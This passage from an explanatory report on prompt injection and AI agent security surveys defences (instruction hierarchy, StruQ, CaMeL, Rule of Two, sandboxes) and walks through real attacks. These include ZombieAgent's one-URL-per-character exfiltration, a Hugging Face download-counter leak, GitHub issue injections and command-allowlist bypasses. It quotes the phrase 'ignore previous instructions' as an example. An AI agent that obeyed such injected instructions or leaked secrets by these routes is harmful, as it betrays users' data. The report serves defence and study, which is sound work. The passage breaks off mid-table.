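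Attackers can also start from the patch, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows what the maker repaired. *CyberBinGym* (2026) measured how well agents do this when they have only the compiled programs. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 triggered the vulnerability in 88% of cases and turned it into a working exploit in 20%. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 reached 85% and 6%. On a subset of 20 tasks, access to the patched program raised Codex's exploit rate from 10% to 25%. Once a patch is released, owners therefore increasingly need to install it before attackers use it to build an exploit, and a filter has to protect them until they do.

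None of these experiments tested a current model against a firewall whose owners kept updating it, so they do not show how many hours or days sooner attackers can now get past a filter. But together with Kettle's automated discovery of new request-smuggling variants, they make it very likely that a filter rule now delays attackers for less time than it did during the Log4j attacks in 2021. The drop should be greatest for rules that match the text of known attacks. A filter that meets all four conditions should remain nearly as effective, because a faster search does not help when there is no variant to find.

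AI also helps defenders. Vercel used it to reproduce researchers' reports and turn them into test cases, which the company now runs whenever its firewall changes. Vercel also had an AI agent prepare the code changes customers needed to upgrade Next.js, so they could install the fix before another bypass appeared.

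## Why language models do not reliably separate instructions from data

A database engine uses SQL's grammar to work out which words in a query are commands. Language models take commands in ordinary language, which has no fixed rule for telling an order to the reader from an order that the text merely contains. Prompt injection exploits this. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines it as causing a model, or the application around it, to treat an attacker's content as instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the instructions in a web page, an e-mail or a file that a model will read later. Jailbreaking, a related term, usually means getting a model to break its safety rules.

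### One sequence of tokens

Suppose a company offers an assistant that handles e-mail. The developer writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, which tell the model to help the customer with her mail and never to reveal passwords. The customer types "Summarise this morning's messages". The application fetches the messages and joins all three texts, with control tokens between them to mark who is speaking. The result is one sequence of tokens, x₁ to xₙ, from which the model calculates how probable each possible next token is:

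P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The application picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. If the answer contains a command to send an e-mail, the application sends it.

Every token a language model generates can depend on any earlier token, whoever wrote it. A sentence in a stranger's e-mail goes through the same calculations as the developer's instructions. Control tokens mark where the e-mail begins, and a filter can stop outsiders from forging them, but they are also tokens in the sequence, and their effect on the answer depends on what the model learned in training. Nothing else enforces the boundary. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP, likewise says that no reliable mechanism gives the system prompt more privilege than the user's request or the material an agent retrieves (Poireault,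 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

Makers cannot train models to ignore all instructions in documents, because customers want models to follow some of them. For example, a programmer may ask an assistant to install a tool by following the guide on the tool's website. A shop owner may ask it to do whatever the accountant asked for in the latest e-mail.

The same sentence can therefore be legitimate or hostile. "Please send the signed contract to this address" is an ordinary request from a client's lawyer and an attack from somebody impersonating the lawyer. In the earlier model of filtering, this string is in both the attack set and the legitimate set, so no string filter can be both complete and usable. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add that a string harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

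Prompt injection would still work if flawless programmers rewrote all the code that runs the model, which suggests a design-level vulnerability under the perfect-implementation test. But developers train a model's behaviour instead of writing it as code, and some publish rules for how it should behave. OpenAI's rules give text in web pages and tool results no authority by default, so a model that obeys an injection is breaking its specification. That could also count as an implementation flaw, but programmers can't fix it by correcting a line of code, because the behaviour comes from billions of numbers that the training process adjusted together.

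### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argued that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete fix.

In the post's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs. One candidate includes hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model follows the instruction. The attack resembles SQL injection, which parameterized queries prevent by enforcing the database engine's distinction between commands and data. A language model only predicts the next token, so every defence is an attempt to add a distinction that the technology lacks. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and that they should treat the model as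 an "inherently confusable deputy", a variation on Hardy's term, and reduce both the chance of an attack and the harm it can do. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable.

Parameterized SQL queries work because a database can use a surname without interpreting it. But a language model has to interpret a CV to score it, and it does this with the same calculations it uses to interpret its instructions.

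The premise about the next token is true, but it shows only that current models have no enforced boundary between instructions and data. It doesn't rule out building a model with an enforced boundary, or current models learning a fairly good one. Computer memory also stores commands and data as the same kind of numbers, yet processors can keep them apart by labelling regions of memory and enforcing the labels. David C mentions one such scheme, in ARM processors. Models can also learn distinctions that nobody built in. For example, a model can translate "Close the window" into French without treating it as a request.

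The telephone network had no way to check the idle tone at the far end of a trunk because the necessary information was missing there. Language models also lack information, but that is only part of the problem. Control tokens can mark a passage as coming from an e-mail, but they don't show whether the customer would want the e-mail's instructions followed, since the accountant's message and the fraudster's carry the same label. More labels, such as one for a verified sender, would help in some cases, but in others the customer has never said what she wants, and the model has to guess.

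These premises support a forecast, not a proof, and David C accordingly writes of "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection. The word "inherently" slightly overstates the argument, which rests on how models work today. The practical advice still holds, because if one wrong action would be ruinous, even a deputy that an attacker can confuse only once in ten thousand attempts needs limits on what it can do.

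David C also warns against blocking phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can rephrase them in infinitely many ways. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list other ways to evade such filters, such as switching to another language, script or set of Unicode characters, and conclude that filtering by wording alone is fragile. Most recent work therefore tries to change how the model treats the text, or uses another model to judge its meaning.

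### Training models to rank instructions

In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy in which the developer's system prompt ranks above the user's request, and both rank above outside content such as web pages and search results. They used training examples to teach a model to ignore lower-ranked text that contradicted higher-ranked text, while still following lower-ranked instructions that fitted the task.

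The model learns a tendency from such examples, and the tendency can be very strong. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's October results, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones, so its failure rate was hundreds of times higher for the indirect kind. The previous generation had the same weakness, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A likely reason is that a direct attack often openly contradicts the system prompt, while an instruction in a document can look like part of the task.

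The training examples also matter, and more of them can give a worse result. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

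In the worst case, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, and on 11 against the other copy. The test was small and used tasks chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them, but the copy trained on the larger collection did worse in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition. Once a tool found a trick that worked, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished, it kept rewording it. The tools had checks meant to force variety, but the checks compared wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters. Training on such a collection is like adding more spellings of one attack to a blocklist.

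The researchers' system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the model to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks worked less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 hard cases.

### Marking the data

Another approach makes the boundary between instructions and data easier for the model to recognise. David C notes that even wrapping outside content in XML tags, which are labels at the start and end of a passage, can make injection harder. But if the tags are ordinary text, an attacker may be able to imitate them.

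StruQ, which Sizhe Chen, Julien Piet and colleagues published in 2024, instead uses reserved tokens to mark the boundary between the developer's instruction and the data. A program outside the model puts each in its own section, inserts the tokens, and deletes any copies of them from the data. The researchers also trained the model on examples where the data section contained an extra instruction and the correct answer did not follow it. Both parts are necessary because the deletion stops an attacker from forging a boundary, and the training teaches the model not to follow instructions in the data.

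Handwritten injections then almost never worked. Attacks still often succeeded when a program had optimised them against the model by trying many small changes to the text. The follow-up method, SecAlign, shows the model two answers to each poisoned example and trains it to prefer the one that obeys the developer over the one that obeys the attacker. This considerably lowered the success rate of optimised attacks. ASIDE, a separate project, changes the model itself to give each token a different internal representation when it appears as data, a distinction that an attacker who controls only the text cannot remove.

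StruQ can delete every reserved token from the data, because the list of those tokens is fixed. But the model still has to learn not to follow instructions in the data section, so an attacker who cannot forge the boundary can write an ordinary sentence there and hope that the model acts on it. ASIDE permanently labels each token as instruction or data, but the model still has to learn how to use the label. These methods suit programs that only summarise or classify text better than they suit an assistant that has to carry out the accountant's request.

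### Classifiers that judge meaning

A learned classifier is a model trained to recognise injections, and it usually reads the input before the main model does. It can catch a paraphrase or translation that a string filter would miss, because it responds to more than the exact characters. But it is also a statistical model, so an attacker can search for text that it misjudges. Classifiers are also subject to the theoretical limits on filters that run much faster than the model they protect.

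A classifier that blocks attacks well can still keep an agent from finishing its tasks. In experiments Help Net Security describes, a classifier called PromptGuard stopped slightly more attacks of one kind than PIPETTE, a defense that leaves the document in place and is designed to make the model ignore the attack. But PromptGuard discarded every document it flagged, including the information the agent needed, so the agent finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time. In tests without attacks, PIPETTE's version of Qwen3-4B finished 64.95% of tasks, slightly more than the original model's 61.86%.

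Classifiers can also be useful as one layer among several. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent. Without added safeguards, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time. When Anthropic added one layer that scans incoming data for hidden instructions and another that blocks dangerous actions, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. Without these layers, attacks on the older and smaller Sonnet 5 succeeded only 0.93% of the time, so a more capable model is not always more resistant.

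Tests with fixed attacks can make any of these defences look stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from several AI companies and universities attacked 12 published defences, including trained models and classifiers, with methods adapted to each one. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. The result applies to those defences, not to the products of late 2026, but it is a good reason to ask how hard testers tried to break a defence before reporting that it works.

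### Success rates in 2026

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, runs a widely used test of indirect prompt injection. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions with cash prizes and keeps its test items private so they stay out of training data. The test's main measure is how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results that Anthropic published in July. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives scores from the tracker's launch in December.

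| Model | Scores published | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | July 2026 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 43.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | December 2026 | 2.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | December 2026 | 94.3% |

The July and December rows may not be comparable, because the tracker now lists version 2.0 of the test. The differences within each set are too large to dismiss. In December, Anthropic's models came close behind Google's two, and open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test, but also describes the new model as more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious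 instructions.

The best models have improved quickly. In the same kind of Gray Swan test, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for its successor, Opus 5. Simon Willison, the developer who named prompt injection in 2022, also thinks that training by the large companies is making attacks much harder. Willison (2026) describes a test in which people made 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 by e-mailing it, and all of them failed.

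VentureBeat reports that attackers never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. But when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. Success rates therefore depend on the model, task, safeguards and attackers, so a buyer should look for a test that resembles the intended use.

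### Why a low rate is not a guarantee

An attacker who can retry does not need a high chance of success each time. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If 15 attempts were independent and each had that chance of success, at least one would succeed about 38% of the time (1 − 0.969¹⁵). The measured rate was 20.0%, so either the attempts were not independent or their chances of success were not uniform.

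The gap makes sense if some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that each attempt succeeded 15.5% of the time in a fifth of the test cases, and never in the rest. The average for a single attempt would still be 3.1%, but the attacker would succeed within 15 attempts in only about 18% of cases. That is close to the measured figure, though other patterns would fit too. The owner of a system then can't tell from the average whether the system is one of the easy cases, which is the important question.

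More attempts still help the attacker. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for a model that Anthropic has since replaced. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula would have predicted 99% for 100 attempts, so assuming that attempts are independent again overstates the danger, but 63% is still high.

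Real attackers may also do better than a test suggests, because they can learn from each failure and choose the easiest target. They can also send the same injection to many people. If it reaches a million agents and works on one in a thousand, the expected number of successes is a thousand, whether or not the attempts are independent.

A perfect test score does not rule out successful attacks. If Opus 5's 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of the attacks it will face, zero successful attacks would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. Attackers do not choose their attacks at random, so the real uncertainty is larger. A parameterized query, by contrast, protects the structure of a database command for every possible input, including untested ones.

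Schneier concludes that prompt injection cannot be prevented in general, but that defenders are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The 2026 results provide good support for the claim that defenders are improving. His claim that general prevention is impossible is stronger than the NCSC's forecast, and success rates alone cannot establish it.

### The word-repetition case

A case from 2023 shows how a low rate can hide an existing weakness. Researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while, the model produced other text instead, some of it copied exactly from its training data. One answer contained a real person's e-mail address and telephone number. This was not an indirect prompt injection, because the researchers typed the prompt themselves, but it raised the same question of what a patch had fixed.

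The researchers extracted several megabytes of training data for about $200 and estimated that spending more would yield around a gigabyte. They checked that the model had not invented the text by comparing it with about ten terabytes of material from the internet. In the strongest version of the attack, more than 5% of the output was exact copies of training data at least 50 tokens long.

Earlier tests had suggested that ChatGPT almost never reproduced text it had memorized. OpenAI had trained it to behave as a helpful assistant, and this training hid the memorized text from the usual tests without removing it. The new prompt made the model produce it about 150 times more often. The researchers told OpenAI in August 2023 and published their results in November, after the customary 90 days. OpenAI then blocked the prompt.

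The researchers had argued that blocking the request to repeat a word would patch the exploit but leave the vulnerability in place. The vulnerability was that the model had memorized a significant part of its training data and could be pushed out of its usual behaviour. They compared the block to a firewall that stops one dangerous database command while the application behind it still builds queries by joining text.

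Later work supported the original group. In January 2024, researchers at Dropbox reported that OpenAI's filter caught repetitions of a single token but missed repeated phrases of several tokens, which could also release training data. After OpenAI extended the filter, the original group found a method that needed no repetition. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples, to undo the assistant training and recover thousands of memorized passages.

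Itay Yona and colleagues (2025) explained part of the mechanism in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*. The models they studied treat the first token of a text specially, and a long repetition wrongly triggers the same treatment later in the text. Some texts without any repetition also triggered it, so a filter for repeated words would miss them. The researchers proposed a small change inside the model that stopped the malfunction without harming general performance. Unlike a prompt filter, this change works however the attacker writes the text. The memorized data remains in the model, though, and another method may still extract it.

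## Patching attacks on AI agents and limiting what agents may do

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software that carries out its actions. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* calls this software the harness. If the model writes a command to e-mail a file to Ana, nothing happens until the harness turns it into a request to the mail system. The harness also holds the list of permitted tools and the rules about when to ask the user.

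Because the harness is ordinary code, it can enforce rules that the model can only learn to follow most of the time. Suppose the harness of an e-mail assistant refuses to send anything to an address outside the customer's contacts. An injection may get the model to write to a stranger, but the harness stops the message, however the attacker worded the injection. OpenAI advises companies that controls on agents have to work even "when agents are mistaken or misaligned".

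The harness can have faults of its own. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes one in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. A click could start any of nine built-in tasks, but the agent did not check that the click came from the user. Another browser extension could therefore forge a click and make Claude read the user's e-mail. Training the model to resist injections would not have prevented this.

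### Leaks through web addresses

Anyone who runs a website can see which addresses visitors request, including any extra text after the name of the page. An attacker can therefore tell an agent to load an address on the attacker's site with a secret added to the end, and the attacker can then read the secret in the site's log. The agent may load the address in the background, for instance to display an image, without the user noticing.

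In 2025, three researchers at the security company Radware used this method against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent in an attack they called ShadowLeak. The attack needed only one e-mail with hidden instructions, for example in white text on a white background, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer could not detect the leak on its network.

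OpenAI then prohibited ChatGPT from altering or adding to an address before opening it. This stopped the known attack, but Zvika Babo, one of the three researchers, found a variant that complied with the rule. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an e-mail that supplied a separate, ready-made address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT opened them in the order that spelled out the secret.

Babo also got around a rule about ChatGPT's memory, which stores notes about a user between conversations. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat once it had used a connected service such as Gmail, but ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use Gmail afterwards. If a user shared a file prepared by an attacker, the file could plant a lasting instruction in memory to open and obey an e-mail from the attacker before every answer.

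Babo reported these attacks in September 2025, OpenAI fixed them on 16 December, and Radware published them in January 2026. Later that month, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) described a different kind of rule. ChatGPT may load an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise, the agent must try another site or the user gets a warning. OpenAI decided that a list of trusted sites would not be enough, because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere and because frequent warnings teach people to click through them.

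The new rule is much better than the ban on altering addresses, because it relies on something the attacker cannot easily fake. An address that the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain a secret from somebody's conversation. The rule may not have been a response to ZombieAgent. OpenAI's post does not mention the attack, and *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security researcher's blog Embrace The Red, dates the additional checks to around August 2025, before Babo's report. The blogger had also published the trick of using one address per letter in 2023, two years before Babo used it against ChatGPT.

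### How much a choice of address reveals

An attacker can still use publicly known addresses as an alphabet. If an agent can open any of n addresses, its choice distinguishes between n possibilities, so each visit can carry up to log₂ n bits of information. (One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) With 36 addresses, for the letters and digits, that is:

log₂ 36 ≈ 5.2 bits

With n addresses, k visits that arrive in order can carry up to k × log₂ n bits. A random ten-character password of lower-case letters and digits contains about 51.7 bits, so ten visits are enough to reveal it with 36 addresses. With 4,096 addresses, each visit could carry 12 bits, and five visits would be enough. The blogger thinks anyone with a fairly large website probably already has 36 pages in the index, and that an attacker could use thousands.

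The blogger suggests preventing an agent from opening the same address twice in a session. This would disrupt the simplest version of the attack, since many secrets repeat a letter, but it would not reduce the theoretical capacity much. On the tenth visit, the agent could still choose among 27 unused addresses, so ten visits could carry up to:

log₂(36 × 35 × … × 27) ≈ 49.7 bits

That is only two bits less than before. The suggestion would at least cap the leak for the whole session at 138 bits, because the 36 addresses would run out. If the visits arrived out of order, the attacker would learn only which addresses the agent had opened, which is at most 36 bits. A low limit on the number of automatic visits would restrict the leak more directly, but make the agent less useful for research.

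OpenAI's rule still makes the attack considerably harder. Before the rule, an agent could put a whole sentence from an e-mail into one web address. Now the attacker needs pages already in the index, and the model has to follow a long encoding procedure without mistakes. OpenAI claims only that the rule prevents quiet leaks through the address itself. A page the agent is allowed to open can still contain an injection.

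### Coding agents that read strangers' text

On GitHub, a website for sharing code, anyone can post an "issue" reporting a problem with a public project. Some projects automatically run a coding agent on new issues in a job that has access to the project's credentials, and nobody approves the agent's actions. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in February, attackers put an injection in the title of an issue for Cline, a coding tool. They stole a credential for publishing software and used it to release an unauthorised version of Cline.

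Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, tested set-ups of this kind from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the companies' own projects. He presented the results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, an audience member's notes on the talk, describes three rounds of attacks and patches at Anthropic.

In the first round, Anthropic's harness applied 23 checks to the text of each command, many of them for punctuation that can hide one command inside another. Meged used a pre-approved command with an option that names another program to run, which needs no such punctuation. Anthropic then removed most of the shell commands the agent could use.

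Meged next compared two lists in the harness. One contained more than 40 read-only commands that the agent could run without approval. The other, shorter list named the commands that the harness confined to the project's folder. A command on the first list but not the second could read any file, including files that held credentials. Another feature published the command's output in the job's report, and Anthropic stopped the output from being published there.

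In the third round, Meged used a list of about 98 websites that the agent could visit without permission. One was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish an AI model and see how many times people have downloaded it. Meged created 64 entries there, one for each character that could appear in the secret. The agent fetched the entries that matched the secret's characters, and Meged read the secret from the download counters. This is ZombieAgent's method with an alphabet of 64, so each visit carried up to six bits.

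MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) confirms that Anthropic had approved the whole host, so the harness accepted every page on it, including pages an attacker had published. Anthropic fixed the problem in version 2.1.163 of Claude Code. Host allowlists failed in browsers for a similar reason.

Meged told Help Net Security that each of Anthropic's patches fixed the vulnerability he had reported and that none was careless. But he could also tell from each patch where the boundary had moved and where to look next. He thinks paying a bounty for each bypass can encourage a company to treat a recurring design problem as a series of closed cases. Meged builds automated attack-testing tools for a living, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but other researchers found a similar gap. Microsoft (2026) reported that Anthropic's harness removed credentials from the environment of shell commands but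 did not isolate its file-reading tool in the same way. Anthropic responded by blocking access to certain sensitive files.

### Google's and OpenAI's repairs

GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which gives the problem the maximum severity score of 10.0, describes two faults in Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI. The first was that the agent automatically trusted settings files in the project's folder when no user was present, even if a stranger had submitted them. Google changed the trust model so that the owner must now declare the folder trusted before the agent loads those settings.

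The second fault was an enforcement error. In a mode that approved actions automatically, Gemini CLI ignored the details of its allowlist, so an owner who permitted one harmless shell command in effect permitted every shell command. Google corrected the allowlist check.

Meged says Google called its fix an "Update to the Trust Model", and he praised the company for naming the structural problem. The advisory more modestly describes hardening "workspace trust and tool allowlisting", but the change to folder trust fits Meged's description. The change also broke automated jobs that depended on the old behaviour. Google tells owners whose jobs read strangers' text to follow its hardening guide and then set a variable that makes the agent trust the folder again.

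One of OpenAI's jobs had two stages that shared a folder. The first stage read a stranger's issue, and the second had a GitHub credential. An injection could make the first stage write a file of standing instructions, which the second stage would then load and follow. OpenAI split the stages into separate jobs with separate copies of the project and made the sandbox read-only. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* adds that OpenAI now documents the instructions file as untrusted input.

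Meged argues that the individual decisions in these harnesses were often reasonable, but combining them created the danger. It is reasonable to let an agent run a command that only reads a file, and to publish a job's output, but doing both can expose a password. Tymshare's compiler became vulnerable in a similar way when a new permission changed what its old code could do. Meged proposes checking trust again when one component uses another's output, instead of relying on an earlier label such as "read-only".

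Labels can also go out of date. The Hacker News describes an attacker who can edit issues but cannot start the Claude agent. The attacker waits until a trusted user's issue has started the agent, then changes the issue's text before the agent reads it. The harness has checked who posted the issue, but the agent reads text that person did not write.

### Anthropic's threat model

At first, Anthropic did not accept Meged's way of reading files outside the project as a vulnerability. According to the audience member's notes, the company replied that this was outside its threat model, meaning the attacks it commits to preventing, and that it had never intended the restriction as a security barrier. It added that it would be interested in reports of a way to steal data or gain more privileges.

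Anthropic's position is defensible. Coding agents have to read files, and a programmer may want help with a file outside the project. Reading a file does no harm if nothing can leave the machine. Microsoft takes a similar view of bypasses of its defence-in-depth features.

However, the same software also ran unattended in jobs where strangers could influence the agent and the files it could read included credentials. Meged soon found a way to get the credentials out. After Anthropic closed that route, he could still read the files, so he only needed another way to send out what he read, and he used the download counters. His argument is therefore stronger for unattended jobs, though Anthropic's position is easier to defend when a programmer is watching the agent. The notes only summarize Anthropic's reply, so the company may have drawn this distinction itself.

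### A blocklist and an allowlist for commands

Two official records from 2026 show different ways lists of commands can fail. The first concerns MS-Agent, ModelScope's framework for building agents. Its harness checked shell commands against a blocklist of regular expressions. CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) explains that attackers could get past the list by encoding a command, disguising it, or writing it in a different syntax (CVE-2026-2256). CERT/CC notified ModelScope in January and had received no statement when it published the warning in March. It recommends a strict allowlist and stronger isolation.

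Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, already had an allowlist of commands. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22708*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, some commands built into the shell could run without being on the list or approved by the user. An attacker could use these commands to change environment variables, which influence how other programs behave. *The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) shows that a familiar, approved command could then start a program of the attacker's choice.

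In the earlier model of filtering, the effect of a string s was I(s). A shell command's effect also depends on the environment e, so it is better written as I(s, e). A list that checks only s cannot guarantee a harmless effect if an attacker can change e.

Lisichkin, of Pillar Security, concludes that makers should stop using allowlists and let agents run any command inside an isolated environment, but his evidence doesn't fully support this. The attack worked even with an empty allowlist because Cursor let certain commands bypass it. If Cursor had applied the list to every command, the attacker could not have changed the variables that way. Cursor fixed the problem by asking the user about any command its parser cannot classify.

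Lisichkin is right, though, that developers often approve commands that are far too powerful. Approving Python, for example, lets an agent do almost anything, because it can then run any Python program. Cursor now describes its allowlist as "best-effort" and warns that bypasses are possible.

### Separating the plan from untrusted data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models instead of trying to recognise dangerous text or commands by their wording. Suppose a customer asks an assistant to send the minutes of Monday's meeting to Ana. The first model sees only this request and writes a short program that finds the minutes, looks up Ana's address and sends them to her. If the program needs information from a document, a second model, which cannot use tools, extracts it.

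Ordinary code runs the program and labels each value with its source and the people allowed to see it. Before each action, the code checks these labels against a policy. An injection in the minutes cannot add a step, because the plan existed before any model read them. Parameterized queries protect databases in much the same way.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo, a standard test of agents that use tools. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and no injection of the kind it is meant to stop succeeded. It used almost three times as many tokens.

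CaMeL does not try to stop an injection that only distorts a text, for example by putting a false statement in a summary. Its designers also demonstrated two ways to leak information indirectly, one of them through errors that an attacker triggers. The labels can be wrong from the start if a customer pastes a stranger's text into her own request, because the system treats her whole request as trusted.

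The hardest cases arise when outside text is supposed to determine the action. If a shop owner asks the assistant to do whatever the accountant's latest e-mail requests, no one can write the full plan without reading the e-mail. CaMeL can ask the owner to approve the action, but people who receive many such questions tend to stop reading them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also objects that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and that some features inherited from Python make it difficult to prove in advance where information will go.

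### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler design rule. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent. An ordinary e-mail assistant has all three, so its maker must restrict one. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without private data, or wait for the customer to approve each outgoing message.

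The agents in the ZombieAgent and GitHub attacks had all three properties. The Hacker News follows the same reasoning when it advises project owners to give any job that reads untrusted text only the credentials it needs to run, and to remove tools that could send data out.

The rule doesn't require anyone to recognise an injection, but it can be hard to apply. Most people would not describe fetching a page from Hugging Face as sending a message, yet Meged used such a fetch to send a secret. A similar difficulty arises in Meta's example of a travel assistant, which may visit only addresses supplied by trusted sources, not ones it constructs. The assistant's choice among those addresses can still reveal something to whoever runs the sites.

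Meta acknowledges that users may approve warnings without thinking, and that human approval doesn't suit agents that work in the background. It is researching AI overseers for such cases. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* gives some reason for caution about automatic supervision. It describes how injections in a software library made Claude Code in "auto-mode" and OpenAI's Codex in "auto-review" run an attacker's code. The agents had been asked to check the library for security problems.

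### Sandboxes and least privilege

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. Least privilege is the broader principle of giving a program only the powers it needs. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) applied both to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. In its scenario, a developer uses the assistant to answer customers of a booking service, and a malicious customer sends an e-mail to steal other customers' records.

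The attacker has to achieve two things: take control of the assistant and get the data out. For each, the researchers rated the likelihood of the easiest route as low (1), moderate (2) or high (3). Since the attacker needs both, they took the lower of the two ratings and multiplied it by the impact, which was also high. Without a sandbox, the risk was:

min(3, 3) × 3 = 9

They then put the assistant's shell in a sandbox with no network connection, which blocked one way of sending data out. But its e-mail and messaging tools ran outside the sandbox, so the assistant could still e-mail the records to the attacker, or put them in the address of an image that the developer's messaging app would load automatically. The easiest route was still rated 3, so the risk stayed at 9.

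The risk fell only when the researchers added an allowlist of e-mail recipients and a filter that removed or rewrote addresses containing encoded data. Every route for getting data out was then rated low, which brought the risk score to min(3, 1) × 3 = 3, although a successful injection was as likely as before. This is a good reason to doubt Lisichkin's proposal to rely on isolation alone. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also argues that a sandbox alone is not enough, because an injection can put private data in a plausible message if the agent may send e-mail.

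In another scenario, the researchers lowered a risk score from 6 to 3 by giving the assistant read-only access to the database. This also protects against accidents, such as a model omitting which booking to change and altering all of them. The scores are expert judgements on a coarse scale, so a fall from 9 to 3 does not mean that two thirds of attacks would fail. The comparison is more useful for showing which attack routes a control leaves open.

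### Testing a defence outside the model

Narisetty and colleagues point out that most of the evidence for defences outside the model comes from tests with fixed sets of attacks, and that such tests had already made many trained models and classifiers look stronger than they were. In June 2026, they therefore tested Progent, which checks every tool request against rules about permitted tools and their inputs. Ordinary code applies the rules, but a language model writes them and can update them during a task.

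The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, which also wrote Progent's rules. The researchers used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications and ran the experiment three times. Besides a standard injection, they wrote one that presented the harmful action as a routine, authorised step, hoping the model would add it to the rules.

| Application | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | Progent | Progent, adapted attack | Tasks completed under standard attack: no defence | Progent |
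|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
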